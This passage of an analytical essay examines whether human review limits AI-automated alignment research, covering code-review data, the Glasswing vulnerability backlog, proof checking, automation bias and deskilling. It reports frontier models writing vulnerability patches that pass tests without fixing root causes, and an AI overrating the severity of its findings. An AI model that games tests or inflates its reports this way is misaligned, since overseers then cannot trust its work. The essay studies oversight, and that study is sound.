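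Finding no flaws in a small sample is also weak evidence that the rest of the output is sound. If a team reads 20 random results from a long stream and all are sound, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of the rest are flawed. To get the 14% below 1%, it would have to read about 300 results without finding a flaw.

If the team refuses to use anything it hasn't read, the queue grows by 130 results a week. After ten weeks it would take more than a year to clear. Most organizations wouldn't accept that delay, so too much output can lead to less careful checking instead of a long queue.

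### Software review under pressure

One software company responded to the extra output mostly by checking less of it. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

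People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviews also became thinner, as reviewers commented on 21% of changes, down from 39%, and still approved about half without comment.

The amount of unreviewed code grew more than these percentages show. For every 100 changes before the increase, there were about 310 afterward. People commented on 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the later 310, an increase roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

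The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. Perhaps much of the human review had never caught important problems, or the AI reviewers caught them instead. But He and colleagues warn that reversals miss some defects and don't show whether code becomes harder to maintain. Developers also reverse a change only if someone notices that the software has gone wrong. Users may complain about a broken feature within hours, but a safety test that measured the wrong thing may go unnoticed.

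The company could double its output because it didn't insist on human review. A team that needs a person to understand each important result can't skip that review, so the same AI tools would speed it up less.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar gap between writing code and finishing software. The study combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But according to MIT Sloan's summary of the study, projects increased by only 50% and releases by only 30%.

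Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. In the constant-elasticity (CES) formula, if the two started with equal weight, more AI effort alone could raise output by at most 26%.

The study doesn't establish that checking was the bottleneck. Developers also have to decide what to build and make the parts work together, and a release can contain more changes than before. Demand may also be a limit, because the number of new apps rose moderately while total app use didn't rise.

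### The backlog of security flaws

The clearest example of a queue is in computer security. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude Mythos models to look for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. Outside security firms check many of the findings in open-source software before Anthropic reports them to the projects' maintainers. The table compares the counts for May 22, from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), with those for November 2, from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

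| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Share of those checked that were real | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, Claude found about 91 possible vulnerabilities a day, and the firms checked about 27. At that rate, the firms would need nearly three years to get through the ones that nobody had checked or reported, even if Claude found no more. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step".

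Patching is also slow, since maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the reported flaws. Anthropic had also sent them 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without the outside check, in some cases at their request. This shortens Anthropic's queue but gives maintainers more reports to handle. According to the Atlantic Council, the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said that security reports had doubled in a year.

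The number of fixes is disputed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, 15 more than in September. The dashboard's count was higher and also rose over about the same period, from the 421 that Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) compared with the ledger's 202. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) considers VulnCheck's criticism partly justified and notes that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft quietly fix in their own software.

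The 94.2% figure also overstates how useful the findings are. It includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker couldn't normally reach the affected code. VulnCheck reports that curl's developers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service because they didn't describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and hadn't yet assessed the other nine. This is only one project, but it illustrates that a finding can be correct and still not be worth a maintainer's time.

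Having AI write the patches might relieve the maintainers, but those patches need checking too. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious vulnerabilities under varied conditions. The models rarely succeeded. They often added code that passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying cause.

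Some scientists expect a similar problem in their own fields. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers. It identifies the biggest question for policymakers and science funders as how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

### Checking that scaled

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem avoided having to wait for people to check one kind of claim. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs had previously taken experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

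The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Even billions of inputs are a tiny fraction of those possible, while a proof covers all of them within stated limits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of the points where tests feed data into the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

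People can trust such a proof without reading it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that the program that checks proofs is small and has itself been verified. If the AI invents a step, the checker rejects the proof and the AI has to try again. In the example with 150 results, checking all of them this way would take almost no human time, but it would only catch flaws that the proven property rules out.

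A proof checker can't determine whether the property being proved is the one that matters. An encryption library that returned every message unencrypted could still be proved never to crash. The proof also doesn't cover a real processor that behaves differently from the model of it used in the proof.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove and how to model the software. Their employer sells verification services, so it benefits if this is hard, but they also give AI a lot of credit. They describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software kit into formal logic. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests fixing real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but they don't think it can yet establish whether the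 code is correct.

Anthropic's project probably scaled so well partly because the property was simple and nearly the same for all 239 entry points. People could decide once that a program should exit normally, without a crash or memory error, and reuse that decision. A team that needed a different property for each result would have much more to decide.

### What the remedies still ask of people

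AI reviewers are already common in software, but people often check their comments. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of developers in which 79% used AI to help them understand pull requests, and 89% checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they were reviewing were valid. AI review can still save time, since confirming a problem is usually easier than finding it.

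To learn what the AI missed, though, people have to read some of the work it approved, not just review its comments. In the example, three of the 120 results that the filter passed were flawed. A team that read 20 of them would have a 58% chance of finding none of the three. Planting known flaws takes less work, but it tests only for flaws that someone has thought of.

An AI reviewer could also rank results so that people read the most important ones first, but this saves time only if the ranking is selective. Garrity compared severity ratings for vulnerabilities that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Rating nine in ten findings as urgent barely helps people decide where to start.

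Debate between AIs is meant to make each check faster, because the judge reads a short exchange about the disputed point instead of the whole result. If that took an eighth of the time, the team could judge all 150 results. If debates exposed 60% of the flaws, the team would find nine and miss six, instead of missing 13. But the judge still has to recognize which side is right, and this method failed in OpenAI's physics debates when the arguments were long and complicated. Debate might therefore be least effective for the results where the team most needs it.

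Another remedy is to have AI distill many results into a few. Some of this is easy to justify, such as removing duplicates, because nobody needs to read about the same bug twice. Anthropic lowered its count of reported vulnerabilities in November after discovering that many duplicated its other findings.

Distilling research into broader conclusions is riskier. Suppose the agents turn the 150 results into ten conclusions, each of which depends on 15 results. If one result in ten is flawed and the flaws are independent, each conclusion has a 79% chance of depending on at least one flawed result. People could read all ten conclusions in an afternoon without noticing the flaws. The risk is much smaller if each conclusion would still hold without a few of its results, so reviewers would need to ask how many it could lose and then check the results it requires.

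All three remedies let people read less, but people have to spend some of the time saved finding out when a remedy fails. A remedy is probably worth using when its failures are easy to recognize afterward.

### Code, proofs and neither

Alignment research includes work at both extremes. The table compares four kinds of work by how a mistake would come to light.

| Work in alignment research | What it resembles | What exposes a mistake | What people still have to judge |
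|---|---|---|---|
| Code for training and experiments | Ordinary code | Crashes, failed tests and strange results | Whether the code tests what the write-up claims |
| Software that contains or monitors an AI, and mathematical results | Proofs, where someone can state the property exactly | A proof checker | Whether the property matters and the assumptions hold |
| Possible misbehavior that an auditing agent reports | Security flaws | Running the model again | How serious the behavior is |
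| Interpreting evidence and assessing overall safety | None of these | Often nothing before deployment | Nearly everything |

The comparison with code is imperfect because research code can fail silently. If an agent swaps the "honest" and "deceptive" labels in part of a dataset, the program will still run normally and produce a plausible score. The steady rate of reversals in He and colleagues' study is therefore only mildly reassuring, even for this kind of work.

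Security reports may be the best guide to what will happen with automated audits. Agents could report thousands of odd behaviors, and most could be real in the sense that the model repeats them. A few researchers would then have to decide which ones matter, as curl's developers do with reported security flaws. An overall safety assessment would be even harder to check, because nobody can reproduce a catastrophe to confirm that the assessment was wrong, the way an outside firm can reproduce a vulnerability to confirm that it exists.

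An alignment team could find out whether review is the bottleneck by recording, for each result, when the agents finished, when a person first read it, how long the reading took and whether the reader objected to anything. A growing queue of unread results would suggest that it is, but a short queue wouldn't rule it out, because reviewers might be approving results without reading them properly, as many at the software company probably did. The team should also track how many results people approve without comment, and have someone recheck a random sample of approved results much more thoroughly. If the share of flawed results in that sample rises in busy weeks, reviewers have too much to read.

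The team could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning some projects twice as much reviewing time and others twice as much agent time, then counting the results that survive a thorough recheck. In the original example, the team reads 20 results a week and finds about 18 of them sound. Doubling the agents' output to 300 would leave that number at about 18, while doubling the reviewing time would raise it to about 36. If neither change made much difference on real projects, the team would have to look for another limit, such as the questions it was asking.

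## Whether researchers lose judgment by relying on AI

More reviewing time helps only if reviewers can recognize a flawed result, and working with AI every day may make them worse at this. Relying on AI could weaken human judgment in four ways, though supporters of mixed teams tend to treat that judgment as fixed. People may accept wrong output that they would have caught on their own (*automation bias*). They may lose skills they no longer practice (*deskilling*). Newcomers may never acquire those skills. And a whole field may narrow its attention to the questions AI handles well.

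Messeri and Crockett (2024) raised this worry early, in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. They point out that scientists always depend on what their colleagues know, and argue that scientists are starting to trust AI in the same way. This can produce an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something much better than they do. The essay reports no new experiments.

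### Accepting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. About two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which the experimenters had secretly told to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting one to others. Those with access consulted it on just over half the problems. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

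That figure exaggerates the harm. People without the chatbot got only 45.8% of the problems right, so many who accepted a wrong answer would have been wrong anyway. The overall scores are a better guide. With access to the chatbot, people got 71.0% right on problems where its answer was right and 31.5% where it was wrong. If people behaved the same way regardless of the chatbot's reliability, access would raise their average score as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time.

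Deferring to AI can therefore be sensible for someone who just wants a good answer, but it is a serious fault in a reviewer, whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. In a later experiment, paying people for right answers and giving them feedback after each problem didn't eliminate the effect.

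Experts working in their own field may resist wrong AI advice better than volunteers solving puzzles. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks that suited their work, while five of the nine that did used online workers with no stake in the outcome. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), respondents from the US military academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice less often than the general public did.

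But expertise doesn't solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had made them up.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
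| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 test mammograms, far more often than a system in clinical use would be. The experiment shows that experts can be misled, but not how often they are misled in hospitals. Training may not be enough to prevent this. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and those who received wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who didn't. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

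People can also miss a problem because the AI didn't flag it. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and had an unusually high share of errors, but its result is the most worrying of these for alignment. If an auditing agent reports nothing suspicious, the team might be less likely to find a hidden problem than if it had never run the agent.

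People also defer to wrong advice from other people. When experimenters told doctors that the same wrong advice came from a human expert instead of an AI, the doctors' accuracy suffered about as much. A team without AI would still defer to its senior members when they were wrong. AI makes the problem larger mainly because it produces much more output, and checking that output takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's labels when a correction took extra effort.

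### Losing a practiced skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers before and after the centers introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months after, that rate was 22.4% in the procedures they did without the AI.

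Sánchez gives a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, based on 1,443 procedures. The procedures were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of procedures before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this difference almost disappeared after adjusting for which doctor performed each procedure.

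Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, so they may have become less attentive whenever it was off. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it and could readjust. The experienced Norwegian doctors had also found no more polyps with AI than without it, which suggests they never relied on it much.

A drop in attention or effort would be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but it can happen very quickly. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems in sessions of about 15 minutes. In the second experiment, people who had GPT-5's help until the last three problems solved 71% of those three, while people who never had it solved 77%. Among those who had help, people who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for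 hints solved 76%. People are unlikely to forget fractions in 15 minutes, so the difference probably came from missed practice or less willingness to try.

People can forget skills they haven't used for years. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who had used an automated system, though not an AI one, for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks.

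No published study appears to have tested whether AI safety researchers become worse at judging research after relying on AI. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that AI safety work has overlooked deskilling as a risk to the public. The field also seems to have overlooked the risk to its own researchers.

The closest evidence is self-reported. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some described a "paradox of supervision", in which they needed coding skills to supervise Claude but could lose those skills by using it. One worried more about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to work alone. The respondents had volunteered and weren't anonymous, and nobody tested their skills. The survey dates from August 2025, when more than half of them said they could fully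 delegate at most a fifth of their work.

Other employees were not worried. One admitted losing skills but no longer needed them and expected to be able to relearn them. Others compared the change to the earlier shift to programming languages that manage a computer's memory automatically.

This argument works well for many skills. An alignment researcher who forgets how to format a chart has lost almost nothing. But some routine work keeps judgment sharp. A researcher who reads hundreds of model transcripts may notice odd behavior that no test covers, and Claude now does most of that reading on Leike's team. Similarly, someone who has spent days tracking down a mislabeled dataset is more likely to suspect bad labels when an agent's result looks too good.

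Researchers could also use the time AI saves to improve their judgment. A researcher who sees the results of ten projects a year instead of two gets five times as many chances to learn which ideas work. It is unknown whether people use the time this way, and Anthropic couldn't tell from its survey what its employees did with the hours they saved.

### Never acquiring the skill

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers can randomly decide who gets AI. In a trial at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The group with AI finished the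 tasks only about two minutes faster, a difference that could have been due to chance.

The engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to find errors. This skill is especially relevant to oversight, because people who supervise an AI's code mostly need to recognize when it is wrong.

How people used the AI seemed to matter a lot. Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups by how they used it. The 12 who asked for explanations or worked through the concepts averaged about 69% on the quiz, much like the engineers without AI. The 12 who left the coding or debugging to the AI averaged about 33%. But people chose their own approach, and each group had between two and seven people. They also took the quiz right after the tasks, so their scores may not predict what they would know a year later.

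*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews other experiments that tested people without AI after they had learned with it. The experiments' results vary widely.

| Learners | Help from AI | Later result without AI, compared with learners who had no AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 high-school mathematics students | A standard chatbot | 17% lower |
| The same experiment | A tutor that gave hints instead of solutions | No clear difference |
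| 120 undergraduates | Unrestricted use of a chatbot | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| 211 people in a supervised test | An assistant they could use as they liked | 0.27 standard deviations higher |

In the last of these experiments, people who used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most. Those who used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI helps or harms learning across the population, because the experiments are small and the companies with data on millions of users don't measure what those users learn.

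All of these experiments tested skills with right answers. Nobody has run one on research judgment, which takes years to develop and is much harder to score. Still, people probably won't learn to judge experiments well if they never have to work out why one failed.

### Studying fewer questions

Even if every researcher keeps good judgment, a field can still study too few questions. Messeri and Crockett call this danger an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists think they are exploring all testable hypotheses but consider only those that suit AI tools. They also warn of an "illusion of objectivity", in which scientists believe AI has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and its developers.

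The largest study of this is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024). Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to find about 311,000 papers that had used AI among 41.3 million in six natural sciences. They then mapped the papers, with similar topics close together, and measured how much of the map a batch of papers covered. Batches of papers that used AI covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. This gives researchers a strong incentive to use AI even if their field gets narrower.

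The 4.63% doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. AI papers were less than 1% of the total, and if they added to other research instead of replacing it, the sciences may have covered as wide a range of topics as before. Most of the AI papers also used methods older than language models, and Hao and colleagues left out computer science. They found that AI papers clustered where data was plentiful, which suggests that scientists choose topics where the tools work.

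In alignment research, benchmarks are the equivalent of plentiful data. Chen and colleagues had good reasons to give their agents problems that a benchmark could score, but if most teams do the same, the field could make rapid progress on sycophancy and little on detecting whether a model is scheming. Relying on one or two models could narrow the field further. In the jailbreak experiment, agents soon settled on the same family of methods even when they started from different ideas.

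AI can also widen what people study by reducing the effort that speculative work takes. Anthropic's employees estimated that they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude, including some exploratory work. The effect on a field probably depends on whether researchers put the effort they save into new questions or into more answers to old ones.

### The supply of future judges

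Researchers usually learn judgment by running experiments for several years, seeing which ones fail and discussing them with more experienced colleagues. If AI takes over junior researchers' work, a team gets more done now but may train fewer people who can judge the work later.

Suppose a field has 20 people who can assess the safety of a new model. Each year 10% of them leave, and two people who have just finished five years of hands-on research replace them. The table shows what happens if the field cuts its hiring of juniors today.

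| Years from now | Hiring stays the same | Hiring halves | Hiring stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| 15 | 20 | 13 | 7 |

For five years the cut appears harmless, because people already in training keep arriving. If AI also does the work they would have learned from, the decline starts sooner.

How much this matters depends on how long the mixed stage lasts. If AI matches the best human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, today's juniors will never be needed as judges. If full automation arrives around 2040, Erdil's median date, the field would have about 14 judges by then if it halved hiring and about 8 if it stopped hiring. Those judges would also have to assess much more capable systems. Africa's advice to fund senior researchers instead of people who mainly implement experiments therefore makes more sense if the mixed stage is short.

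Who juniors learn from matters, as well as how many there are. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which novices learn hard-to-explain skills by working beside experts. In the model, automating entry-level work raises output at first, but it can slow later growth even if firms hire as many novices as before, because fewer of them work with the best experts. Technology that lets more novices learn from those experts has the opposite effect. For example, a senior alignment researcher whose agents write the code could spend the extra time teaching.

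Early evidence on how AI affects junior researchers is mixed. In Hao and colleagues' data, teams that used AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on teams that didn't, a much larger drop than for established scientists. But juniors who used AI became project leaders in an expected 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 for those who didn't, so the number of future leaders may not fall as much as the number of juniors. A senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that junior colleagues asked fewer questions, but thought they learned faster by asking Claude. Neither finding shows whether the juniors' judgment got better or worse.

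### Protecting judgment

The simplest safeguard is to commit to a view before seeing the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. They gave up a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%).

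Wrong advice must have overturned more than 7% of the correct judgments it contradicted, because the 560 assessments also include ones where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The AI corrected a wrong judgment in only 29 cases, so the advice did slightly more harm than good.

An alignment researcher could write down what they think a result means before reading the agent's interpretation. The note would also record what the researcher already knew, which would make it harder to count the same evidence twice. But the researcher has to read the data first, so a team with 150 results a week could do this only for the most important ones.

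Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally solve problems without Claude to stay sharp. A researcher who works without AI one day in ten loses at most a tenth of their output. But the Polish doctors also did some procedures without AI, and their detection rate on those still fell. Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

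Unaided practice might work better with feedback, which the doctors rarely had about the growths they missed. A researcher could reanalyze a finished project without seeing its conclusions, then compare the two analyses. For junior researchers, AI can give the feedback. In one of the trials that Fan reviews, 968 people practiced responding with empathy while an AI evaluated their attempts, and they improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. Similarly, a junior researcher could design an experiment and have an AI criticize it.

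Asking the AI to explain its conclusions is less dependable. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. So a link to an experiment that reviewers can rerun should protect them from over-reliance better than a persuasive paragraph would.

To check whether any of this is working, a team could plant known mistakes in some of the agents' reports and track how many each reviewer catches. It would need to plant many, because a reviewer who catches 16 out of 20 might have a true catch rate anywhere from 56% to 94%. People who expect planted errors may also read more carefully than usual. Still, a falling catch rate would be an early warning that reviewers were deferring too much, and telling them what they missed would give them practice.

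A researcher can pass every such test and still work on the wrong question. Funders could keep a field from narrowing by reserving some money for questions that current AI handles badly, and by revising the list of those questions with each new model.
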